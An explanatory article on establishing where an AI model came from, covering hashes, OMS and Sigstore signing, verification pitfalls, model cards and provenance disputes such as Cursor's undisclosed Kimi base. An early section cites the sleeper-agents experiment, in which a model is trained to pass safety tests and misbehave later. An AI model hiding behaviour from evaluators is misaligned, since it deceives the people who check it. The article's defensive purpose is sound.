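# Model signing, training transcripts and model cards: what each can prove about where an AI model came from

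## What someone checking a model's origin needs to establish

The provenance of an AI model is its history: who trained it, on what data, from which earlier model and by what process. A model downloaded from a hosting site such as Hugging Face comes as a folder of files, and nothing in the folder reliably shows this history. Somebody may have altered the files since the developer uploaded them, or the developer may have started from another company's model without mentioning it. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the supply chain of openly available models, describes how an attacker can swap a model for malware and how a developer can train on poisoned or restricted data or with a vulnerable version of the training software. Attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses.

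Three tools supply part of the missing history. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to the model's files, so that a user can detect changes to the files and learn whose key was used to sign them. A model card is the developer's written description of a model's origin, uses, test results and limits. A training transcript records the training data in order, the code and settings, and the successive versions of the model saved during the training run.

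### Weights, checkpoints, hashes and signatures

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. A model with 30 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up about 60 gigabytes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training or at its end. If a laboratory saves one every thousand steps and the run crashes at step 40,600, it can resume from step 40,000. The model it publishes is also a checkpoint, usually the last one.

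A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size, even 60 gigabytes, into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same model by comparing hashes, which are short enough to read over the phone.

A hash alone does not show where a file came from. If the developer posts the hash next to the download, an attacker who breaks into the page can replace both, and they will still match. With a digital signature, the developer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a value from the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the value came from the holder of the private key. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, describes the usual method, in which signing software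 hashes the content first and signs only the short hash. The attacker can still post a malicious file with a correct hash, but cannot put the developer's signature on it without stealing the private key.

### One file, five questions

Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 30 billion weights and publishes it. A company fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset of clinical notes, and publishes the result. A volunteer then quantizes the company's model and uploads that version, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and so takes up about 15 gigabytes instead of 60. A clinic downloads the volunteer's file and runs it on an office computer to summarise patient records. The clinic has never dealt with the laboratory, the company or the volunteer.

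It has five things to find out:

1. Are these the files that the publisher released? The clinic can compare hashes, but only with the volunteer's. Quantization rewrites the weights, so the laboratory's hash and the company's hash will not match the clinic's file even if everyone has behaved perfectly.
2. Who published them? The account on the hosting site might belong to the volunteer, to somebody who took the account over, or to an impostor with a similar name.
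3. Which model and which data did they come from? The volunteer's page names the company's model and the company's page names the laboratory's. Either page could be wrong or leave something out.
4. Did the makers follow the process they describe? The company, for instance, states that it removed patients' names from the notes before training on them.
5. Are the statements about the model's behaviour true? The company reports that the model catches 94% of dangerous drug combinations in a test. The figure may be perfectly honest, but the company measured its own 16-bit model and the clinic runs a 4-bit one.

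Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, a laboratory can put a genuine signature on a model that it trained on stolen data, and a model file of unknown origin can pass every test.

The clinic cannot rely on tests alone, because a developer can prepare a model to do well on known safety tests and behave differently in use. Aguirre and Millet (2024) make this point in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. They cite Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to behave well during evaluation and switch to unwanted behaviour later. An inspector cannot check billions of weights for such a switch the way a programmer checks source code, so it helps to know exactly what went into the training.

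The history is also hard to confirm after the fact. Aguirre and Millet noted that training twice with identical code and data can produce different weights. So even if a developer publishes everything used in training, that doesn't prove the published weights came from it.

### The undisclosed base of Composer 2

The third question, which model a product came from, became an embarrassment for Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, in March 2026. Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 and advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence", but the announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese startup Moonshot AI.

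The omission lasted a few hours. According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have named the base model from the start. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains that Cursor chose it based on internal tests and running costs.

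Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI, and Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. But customers had been choosing the product without knowing where its base model came from, which some of them cared about. Companies and governments increasingly ask where the parts of their software come from. VentureBeat also suggested that Cursor may not at first have met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

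The evidence was also weak. A model identifier is a label that Cursor could have set to anything. Fynn said the previous Composer had blocked this kind of interception, so the discovery depended on an oversight. Customers could not have compared hashes either, because Composer 2 runs on servers and its users never have the files. Cursor settled the matter by admitting it.

### Provenance and lineage

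Kimi K2.5 is part of Composer 2's lineage, the chain of earlier models, datasets and processing steps from which a model descends. Provenance is a broader term. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for data, defining lineage as the record of sources and transformations, and provenance as that lineage plus who created the data, under what authority and with what rights. In the clinic's case, lineage includes the company's training on clinical notes, while provenance also covers whether the hospitals had any right to hand those notes over.

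The clinic's three-link chain is unrealistically simple. Developers now use other models to write training examples, filter web pages, convert scanned documents into text and grade answers, and each of those models has its own lineage. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that reads technical reports, model cards and code repositories, extracts every dependency they mention, and then repeats the search for each model or dataset it finds. Starting from four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the developers hadn't known about.

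One of those chains shows why a "based on" line misses so much. The small open model SmolLM3 learned mathematics partly from a dataset called FineMath. Training the classifier that selected FineMath's pages involved Llama, Meta's family of models, which has its own licence. This raises the question of whether Llama's licence applies to SmolLM3, even if SmolLM3 contains none of Llama's weights.

Adhikesaven and colleagues call a dependency direct if it affects the target model's training or weights, as the classifier does. An indirect dependency influences the developers' decisions without entering the training, for example a model they used only to compare two drafts. Filtering and grading leave little or no trace in the finished weights, so an outsider is very unlikely to identify the models used for them unless the developer discloses them. ModSleuth finds only what developers have disclosed,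 so Adhikesaven and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. A model's list of ancestors may therefore be short because its developer disclosed little.

### Three kinds of claim, and who stands behind them

Most of what the clinic can learn about the model's history will therefore reach it as somebody's statement. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts such statements into three kinds:

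- An integrity claim has the form "A attests that model X has this hash". It covers whether the files are the released ones and, through A's signature, who released them.
- A provenance claim has the form "A attests that model X came from process P with inputs I". It covers the source model, the data and the procedure.
- A property claim has the form "A attests that model X has this property", such as a certain score on a benchmark. It covers behaviour.

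They all include the words "A attests", and CoSAI recommends the claimant model for that part. The producer writes the claim and signs it, which makes it an attestation. The consumer first decides whether to trust the identity behind the signature. If they do, they check that the signature is valid, and if it is, they act on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, they trust that identity less.

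A valid signature establishes that A made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the checker must still trust A for the statement's truth. CoSAI likewise acknowledges that signing does not guarantee that a model performs well, treats people fairly or withstands attack. The arrangement is still useful because it needs no elaborate proof, each organisation can set its own list of trusted signers, and a producer who lies leaves signed evidence of having done so.

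The punishment is the weak spot, because it works only if somebody can discover the lie. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, a guide to the claimant model, asks designers to write down who makes each claim, who believes it, who can verify it and who can catch a false claimant. The owner of a domain can recognise a website certificate that they never requested, and anybody who has a model's file can compute its hash. But there may be nobody outside the company who can verify that it took the names out of the clinical notes, because the notes are confidential.

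CoSAI also requires a new signature whenever someone changes a model by fine-tuning, quantization or any other technique, so the clinic's file can carry the volunteer's signature but not the laboratory's. The volunteer can truthfully attest to having quantized a company model with a particular hash, but knows no more about the notes than the clinic does.

### What the clinic, an auditor and a regulator each need

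Before loading the file, the clinic has to know that it is the one the volunteer released, and who the volunteer is. It also needs trustworthy test results for the 4-bit model it will run. Similarly, Aguirre and Millet ask that users in general have a verifiable way to identify the specific model and access to its evaluations. The clinic needs to know the file's ancestry mostly so that, if the laboratory announces a flaw in the base model, it can tell that its own file descends from that model.

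An auditor whom the company hires to certify its model has to look further into the model's history. Aguirre and Millet's list for auditors covers the training data, the computing resources and the procedures, so the auditor needs to know both what the model came from and whether the company did what it describes. The auditor will also want to check the 94% figure. The certificate should state the hash of the model examined, because a provider could otherwise pass the audit with one model and deploy another. Even if nobody cheats, the certificate doesn't cover the clinic's model, because the auditor certified 16-bit weights and the clinic has the volunteer's.

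A regulator can leave most of the hash-checking to the clinic, but it needs to know who is responsible for each step, since it cannot fine an anonymous account. It also needs to know which source model and data were used, because licences and privacy law apply to them. Finally, it needs some assurance that the stated process took place and that safety claims made to the public are true. Aguirre and Millet warned that nobody can really enforce legal transparency requirements without technical evidence.

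South Korea's science ministry had to make judgements of this sort in January 2026, in a national competition whose rules required teams to train their models from scratch. It disqualified Naver Cloud. Digital Today reported that Naver's model used some weights from the vision encoder (the part that processes images) of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The encoder was free to use, so the problem was the model's lineage rather than its licensing. Ten outside specialists had reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

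Another contestant, Upstage, had survived a similar accusation two weeks earlier, as the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports. On 1 January Seokhyun Ko, who heads another AI company, claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, citing a 96.8% similarity in part of one small group of weights. The next day Upstage opened its entire training record at a session streamed live on YouTube, and argued that those particular weights come out alike in any model. Ko apologised on 3 January, mainly for making the allegation so suddenly, and Upstage went on to the second round. However, the record that ended the dispute was Upstage's own, and a company's training log is evidence about a published model only if something ties the log to that model's exact weights.

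## Signing a model's files and checking the signature

Hashes can identify a model's exact weights, and a signature on those hashes shows who vouches for them. Signing a model takes more care than signing an ordinary program because a model is usually a folder containing several weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and sometimes code.

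If the publisher signs each file separately, an attacker can combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature will still be valid. The publisher could instead pack the folder into one file and sign that, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes two drawbacks. A user who needs only one part has to download and check everything, and after a small change to the configuration the publisher has to sign and distribute the whole package again.

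The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that avoids both problems. The publisher signs a list of the model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as working for models of any type and size and covering all the related files as one unit.

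### From a folder to a signature file

Suppose that the volunteer who quantized the clinic's model wants to sign it, and that the folder holds four files. The signing program hashes each file and writes the results into a manifest, which pairs every file's path with its hash. The manifest might look like this, with made-up hashes cut to eight characters:

| File | Size | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|
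| config.json | 1 kilobyte | 5d0e91c2 |
| tokenizer.json | 9 megabytes | b7734fa0 |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 8 gigabytes | 09ac6e1f |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | 7 gigabytes | e2f85b34 |

Each entry includes the path, so even swapping the names of the two weight files would break the match.

The program puts the list into a fixed order and layout, so the same folder always produces the same bytes. It can also compute a root hash over the whole list. CoSAI notes that other documents can then refer to the model by this single hash. If the volunteer later corrects the tokenizer, the tokenizer's entry and the root hash change and the list needs a new signature, but the entries for the 15 gigabytes of weights stay the same.

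Next, the program encodes the manifest using in-toto, an open standard for recording claims about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, identified by hash, and a "predicate", which holds the claim. OMS allows claims about more than the files. CoSAI suggests adding the model card as a field, so that one signature would cover both the card and the weights. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the standard signing tool, mentions the same idea as a future plan.

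The program then signs the statement with the private key and stores the statement and signature together in a format called Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). Finally, it wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. Sigstore is an open-source project that develops signing tools and runs a free public signing service. OMS uses the bundle format even for publishers who don't use that service.

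Signing produces one small file, named `model.sig` by default, which is stored alongside the model. This is called a detached signature because it leaves the model's own files unchanged. CoSAI preferred this to writing the signature into the weight files, because that would require developers to adapt every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

### Checking the files against the signature

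Before the clinic runs the check, it has to decide whose signature it will accept. The signing tool has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification because, according to Sigstore, no sensible defaults exist. Depending on how the publisher signed, the clinic supplies a public key, a certificate it trusts, or an account name and the login service that authenticates it.

For example, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of Granite models to require both the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's login service, because the same name can belong to different people at different services.

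The program then does the following:

1. It opens the bundle and checks that the key or certificate belongs to the accepted signer.
2. It checks the signature on the statement.
3. It hashes the files on disk again, with the method that the publisher used.
4. It compares the hashes with the manifest and accepts the model only if they all match.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the hosting site and edits `config.json`, changing the ID of the token that marks the end of an answer from 2 to 3. Computers store the character 2 as 00110010 and the character 3 as 00110011, so the attacker has changed a single bit. The model may now keep generating text after its answers should have ended.

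The signature on the statement is still valid because the attacker hasn't touched the signature file. But `config.json` now hashes to, say, c418d7ea, while the manifest lists 5d0e91c2, so the program rejects the model. If the attacker also corrects the manifest, the hashes match again but the signature on the statement fails. The attacker's last option is to sign the new manifest with a different key. The files and the signature then agree, and the clinic will reject the fake only if it requires the signer to be the volunteer.

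In a demonstration, Red Hat signs the folder of one of IBM's small Granite models, deletes its configuration file and checks the signature again. The tool reports "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". The message is a little confusing, since the signature is fine and only the folder has changed. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's release notes, version 1.1.0 made this error more informative.

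A check can fail because of a user's mistake rather than an attack. IBM warns users to make sure they have actually downloaded the large weight files and have not added or changed anything in their copy, since either mistake would make the check fail on a genuine model.

CoSAI advises checking a model right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check guards against tampering by people with access to the user's disks. *Sentry* mentions an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. A single check after the download would miss that kind of change.

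Even the later check leaves a short gap, because the processor normally hashes the files before copying the weights to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection between the two processors, could alter the weights after the check, and they propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself. But such an attacker already has deep access to the machine, so for an office computer like the clinic's, the gap matters much less than whether anybody runs the check.

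### Bare keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose the key, and that choice determines what the verifier has to know in advance and what happens if a secret leaks.

Signing with a bare key is the simplest option. The volunteer creates a private and a public key with two commands, signs offline and depends on no outside company. This suits a team that moves models between its own machines, because everyone can get the public key directly from a colleague. It works badly between strangers. A bare public key carries no name or expiry date, so the clinic would need some other reliable way to learn that the key is the volunteer's. *Best practices for signature verifcation* (Josefsson, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, argues that newer signing technologies have abandoned public key distribution. Josefsson admits that distribution has always been a problem for the older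 PGP system too, but credits PGP with attempting it.

A certificate attaches a name to a public key. A certificate authority, which may be a commercial firm or a company's own security department, signs the certificate. A verifier who trusts the authority can accept every signer the authority has approved. Large companies often already have such an authority and can use it for models with few changes. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then nobody else vouches for the name, and Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage this.

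NVIDIA signs its models with a certificate. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the public certificate from NGC, NVIDIA's catalogue of models and software, and to check models against it. Since the models also come from NGC, an attacker who controlled the whole service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or who compared it with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the change.

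With both bare keys and ordinary certificates, the private key may stay in use for years, and someone who steals it can sign with it until the theft is discovered. Publishers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs data without releasing the key. The signing tool has supported such devices since version 1.1.0.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the project's announcement of version 1.0, recommends this procedure for every training pipeline. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated training job proves its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties a key to this identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate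 in Rekor, a public log where anyone can see new entries and nobody can remove one unnoticed. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry, and the program stores this proof in the bundle.

The certificate has long expired by the time the clinic downloads the model, but the clinic can still check that the volunteer signed while the certificate was valid, because the bundle contains the time of the log entry. A thief who finds the key a week later can't use it to make a valid signature.

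Google, whose engineers helped develop the signing tool, recommends Sigstore as the default mainly because most developers don't want to look after keys and replace them after a break-in. Sigstore also records signings in a public log, so a company can discover if somebody signs a model in its name. The owner of a bare key might never learn of such a forgery.

The drawbacks are that the publisher depends on the login service and on Sigstore, and that the signer's account name and the time of signing become public. A company that objects to this can run a private Sigstore system, but then outsiders can't monitor its log. Asked about Sigstore's reliance on a central log, Josefsson did not see it as a major problem, because the design includes independent monitors and witnesses.

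The log doesn't guarantee that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google claims it does. A dishonest publisher could sign two versions, record both in the log and send one of them only to the clinic. Both would pass the check. The extra version would leave a public trace in the log, but somebody would still have to look for it and ask why it exists.

Sigstore is therefore the better choice for most developers making a public release, particularly small ones like the volunteer. A company with a well-run certificate authority has less to gain from switching if it protects its keys and publishes its certificate somewhere independent of its downloads.

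### How long hashing takes

Making the signature itself took about 9 milliseconds in *Sentry*'s test on a GPU. Hashing the model takes much longer because the program has to read every byte.

A model with a trillion parameters (weights) at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each with SHA-256. That means hashing 500 terabytes at 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. At this rate, hashing the 2-terabyte model would take 12 to 24 minutes.

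This is a rough figure. Spoczynski and Melara write that a 100-gigabyte model can take "several minutes". If that means three, the 2-terabyte model would take an hour. *Sentry* reports that hashing the 8.6 gigabytes of GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, 2 terabytes would take about 100 minutes. A publisher with a fast machine and SHA-256 can reasonably expect a time at the lower end of the range.

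SHA-256 processes a file in order because the result for each block feeds into the next, so extra processor cores can't speed up the hashing of a single file. Splitting a model into several files lets each core hash a different one. Red Hat reports that Hugging Face recommends dividing weights into files of around 20 gigabytes, which would give the 2-terabyte model about 100 files. The signing tool can also cut large files into pieces, or shards, and hash each piece separately.

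Using 16 cores at once would cut the 12 to 24 minutes to between 45 and 90 seconds, if the disk could supply 22 to 44 gigabytes per second. A drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second needs nearly five minutes to deliver 2 terabytes, however many cores are used, so the disk soon becomes the bottleneck for very large models.

*Sentry* speeds up hashing by using a GPU. It divides the model's weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at the same time. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single hash remains. The resulting tree of hashes is called a Merkle tree. *Sentry* hashed up to 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor with SHA-256 on a workstation GPU (the RTX A6000) and up to 52 times as fast on a data-centre GPU (the A100).

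*Sentry*'s most striking figure, a 269-fold speedup, is for another hash function, SHA-3. The size of the speedup depends as much on the processor as on the GPU. Modern processors have built-in instructions that speed up SHA-256, so using a GPU helps less with that function. Gains also varied with the model and the method, and in the least favourable SHA-256 test the GPU was only 1.1 times as fast as the processor.

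A 52-fold speedup would cut the time to hash the 2-terabyte model to between 14 and 28 seconds. But the weights first have to reach the GPU, and moving them to a single GPU takes about a minute at the 32 gigabytes per second that Spoczynski and Melara give for the connection. In practice a model of this size runs on many GPUs, and each could load and hash its own share.

Publishers can't switch to *Sentry*'s method on their own, because a Merkle tree produces a different hash from plain SHA-256 for the same file, and the publisher and the user have to use the same method. Version 1.1.1 of the standard tool hashes whole files and shards, and Red Hat listed GPU hashing only as a future possibility. Even 24 minutes is tolerable for a model that someone downloads once, but the delay becomes an obstacle for a company that checks dozens of large models a day or starts new copies of a model whenever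 demand rises.

### What a valid signature proves, and how it can mislead

When the check passes, the clinic knows that somebody who controlled the accepted key or account signed exactly these files. With Sigstore, it also knows when they were signed. It still has to trust the signer about everything else.

A model may already be bad when its publisher signs it. When Google describes the benefits of signing, it assumes that nobody has compromised the computers used for training. If an attacker changes the weights there, the publisher will unknowingly sign the altered version, and checking the signature will reveal only later changes. The remedy is to sign early. CoSAI wants the training system to sign the model as soon as it is produced, and the publisher to sign it again at release. If the two manifests match, no insider altered the files in between. NVIDIA signs just before publishing,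 so its signature does not cover the time between training and release. Early signing also does not protect against poisoned training data, which must be addressed with tests and evidence about the training itself.

Someone who steals the signing key can sign files as the developer. Short-lived certificates and hardware devices both make this harder. With Sigstore, though, a thief can instead break into the developer's account and obtain a valid certificate, so the account needs as much protection as the key once did. The log helps only if the owner checks it for false signatures. The Sigstore project tells signers to watch the log for their own identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a program to do this automatically. Once the owner finds a false signature, users also need to be told, because their software will keep accepting the model until they change their rules.

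A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer is who the account name suggests. Someone could open an account with "Meta" in its name, upload an altered Llama model and sign it. The signature would be valid, and it would satisfy a user who looks only for the word "signed". Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* uses an example from git, the version-control system behind its repositories, to explain why the site supports signatures. Anybody can record a change under Elon Musk's name and email address, and the change will link to Musk's profile on the hosting site. Users can protect themselves by requiring the exact identity and login service, and by getting those details from somewhere other than the model's download page, because an attacker who controls that page can write anything there, including instructions to trust the attacker's account.

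The manifest may not cover every file. If an attacker leaves the volunteer's four files alone but adds a fifth, a Python script that the loading software runs automatically, all four hashes still match. By default the tool treats the extra file as a failure, but since version 1.1.0 it has had an option to ignore unsigned files, and a user tired of error messages may well turn it on. The tool also skips files that belong to git, and IBM's instructions explicitly exclude two such paths. Those exclusions are reasonable because the model doesn't need those files to run.

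The safe approach is to keep the list of exceptions short and never to load anything on it. A user who has to ignore unsigned files can copy the signed ones into an empty folder and load the model from there. CoSAI suggests that hosting sites reject uploads containing files that the manifest doesn't list. It also gives the example of a company that bans pickle, an older file format for weights. Pickle files can run code when someone opens them, so even a signed one is dangerous if the signer is careless.

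A model's files may have been signed by the site that hosts them rather than by the organization that trained the model. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check models from NGC against NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. Users have to trust NVIDIA that these are also the files Meta released, which many will be happy to do.

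OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, in which the site signs each model during upload using the uploader's identity. The site controls who may sign for which organisation. Authors have nothing extra to do, so this would probably get far more models signed than asking every author to install a tool. But it requires the site to act as the login service, so an attacker who took over the site could sign models as any author.

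CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or hacked hosting site altering a model. This is true only if the trainer signs before uploading and the user already knows which identity to expect. The hosting site can then add a second signature to confirm that it has checked the first. With both signatures, the user can see what the trainer and the site each vouched for. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal on the signing tool's project page, the developer ralphbean sketches how to store several signed statements with a model as it moves from its original training to Hugging Face and on to a corporate user.

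A signature doesn't help a user who never checks it. The most promising remedy is to have software do the checking. Sigstore proposes that hosting sites verify signatures and display the result, and that standard training programs sign a model automatically when a developer saves it. A user who relies on the site's result is trusting the site again, so a check on the user's own machine is better. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates models inside Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. A company can set up its rules there once, so employees don't have to remember to run a command.

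Automatic checks can fail silently, though. When a check failed, the command-line program in version 1.0 also reported that verification had passed and returned the code for success, so an automated system that relied on this code would have loaded a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Anyone who sets up automatic verification should test it once on a deliberately damaged model, which takes a minute and would have exposed this bug.

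### Who signs models so far

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. Google announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, its first stable release, in April 2025, in partnership with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Some systems were already using signatures from an experimental earlier version, so the developers soon had to add support for checking those too, which meant accommodating the earlier version's bugs.

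The OMS specification followed on 25 June 2025 and gave other developers a fixed format to build on. In July, OpenSSF published an account of the Kaggle prototype that lists Kaggle and NGC among the hubs with OMS. It also calls the Kaggle work an experiment, so Kaggle's OMS support should not be treated as equivalent to NGC's.

Later adopters have been cautious. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. Version 1.1.1 of the signing tool, released on 10 October 2025, was still labelled "Alpha" in its package information. Red Hat has its own edition, and PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, lists a version of it from 27 April 2026 as a technology preview.

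Hugging Face, the site that matters most to somebody like the clinic, has more limited support for signing. Users can sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository, with GPG, a program for PGP keys. The site shows a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key in the user's account and "Unverified" if it can't confirm the signature. Signing is optional, and unsigned commits get no badge. The "Verified" badge also depends on the account's security, because an intruder who takes over an account can add a new key and get the same badge.

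A signed commit is also less useful to the clinic than an OMS signature. The commit's signature is part of the repository's history, so somebody who downloads only the model files, or gets them from a colleague, has no signature to check. An OMS signature file can be copied with the model to any site or disk.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) reports that, since 8 June 2026, automated jobs on GitHub, GitLab and similar services can publish models by proving their own identity instead of using a stored password or token. Sigstore uses the same kind of proof to issue certificates to training jobs. Hugging Face uses it to decide who may upload, which reduces the danger from stolen passwords but gives the person downloading the model nothing to verify. Publishers can still add an OMS signature to a Hugging Face repository themselves, since it is an ordinary file, but each user then has to find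 out whose signature to expect and run the check.

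## Writing a model card and checking what it says

Even with a valid signature on the volunteer's files, the clinic still has most of its questions about the base model, the clinical notes and the 94% figure. To answer them, it has to read what the makers wrote, usually a model card.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted every released model to come with a document of one or two pages. They worried mainly that models worked better for some people than for others. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and her later research with colleagues showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Developers had published very little that could have warned buyers about these errors.

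The proposal has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training algorithms and settings, licence, related papers, contact address |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect the results |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, how the developer estimated variation |
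| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them |
| Training data | The same details for the training data, where possible |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations such as age and sex |
| Ethical considerations | Ethical questions that the model raises |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining warnings and advice |

Only a small part of a model card concerns the model's origin. The first section covers the developer, the version and the training method, and the sixth covers the training data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and said the developer could then give minimal information, such as how the data was distributed across groups. They also assured companies that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

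None of the suggested fields is for naming the base model. That is a serious gap today because so many developers start from somebody else's weights. Cursor could have filled in all nine sections for Composer 2 without mentioning its base model, Kimi K2.5.

Datasheets and system cards are easy to confuse with model cards. A datasheet describes a dataset, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested publishing one alongside the model card. A system card is a technical report, often very long, on how a company developed, tested and deployed an AI system.

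### How Hugging Face records a model's origin

On Hugging Face the card is a text file called `README.md` in the model's repository. It begins with a block of metadata that software can read, and the rest is ordinary prose. The company that fine-tuned the clinic's model might start its card like this, with invented names:

```
license: apache-2.0
base_model: example-lab/base-30b
base_model_relation: finetune
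datasets:
- example-health/clinical-notes
```

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the site turns these lines into links. The model's page shows the base model and the datasets, and users can search for every model that names a given base. A developer who merges several models lists them all. If the uploader leaves out the model's type of relationship to its base, the site infers it. Another field, `new_version`, points users to a model's successor.

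This makes it easy to follow a lineage that people have declared. But the uploader or the upload software enters the values, and anybody with permission to edit the repository can change them later by pressing "Edit model card". If the company deletes the `base_model` line, the link to the laboratory disappears. A model can also tag a family without being counted as a derivative of it. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 200,000 models that tag Alibaba's Qwen family, but only about 113,000 derivatives.

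The metadata is also imprecise, because the `base_model` value is the name of a repository, and the files in a repository can change. If the laboratory uploads corrected weights under the same name next month, the company's card will appear to refer to the new ones.

A writer can fix this in the prose part of the card. The company should give the exact revision and root hash of the laboratory's model, the versions of its datasets, and the root hash of the model it is publishing. The volunteer should do the same, add the quantization program and its settings, and mark as second-hand anything taken from the company's card, such as the claim that patients' names were removed.

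### How much developers fill in

Hugging Face lets users publish a model without a card, but its *Building a model card* recommends completing as many sections as possible.

In the first large count of model cards, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. They found cards in 32,111 of them, and the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They also searched the cards for keywords typical of each section, and found a training section in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%.

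Some 39.5% of the training sections gave settings such as the batch size, and only 32.7% described the training data, which bears on a model's origin. Multiplying 32.7% by the share of cards with a training section gives only about one card in four that described the data. Software had also written some of the text, since about 85% of the environmental sections matched a template from two of Hugging Face's automatic training tools.

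Model cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (August 2025) found them for 67% of models on the site, with a median length of 238 words.

 It's hard to record a full history in a text that short.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They ran a tool that compiles what it finds in a repository into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's parts and sources. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, at least one dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%.

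It found no statement of intended use for any of them, which is hard to believe. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards by hand and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. The zero is probably a result of how the tool extracts text, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may affect which fields appear. Their other percentages may be too low for the same reason.

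Large companies may disclose no more than hobbyists do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 major developers on 100 indicators, counting information from any public document. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of the fall came from stricter indicators. IBM, which also signs its Granite models, scored 95. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14.

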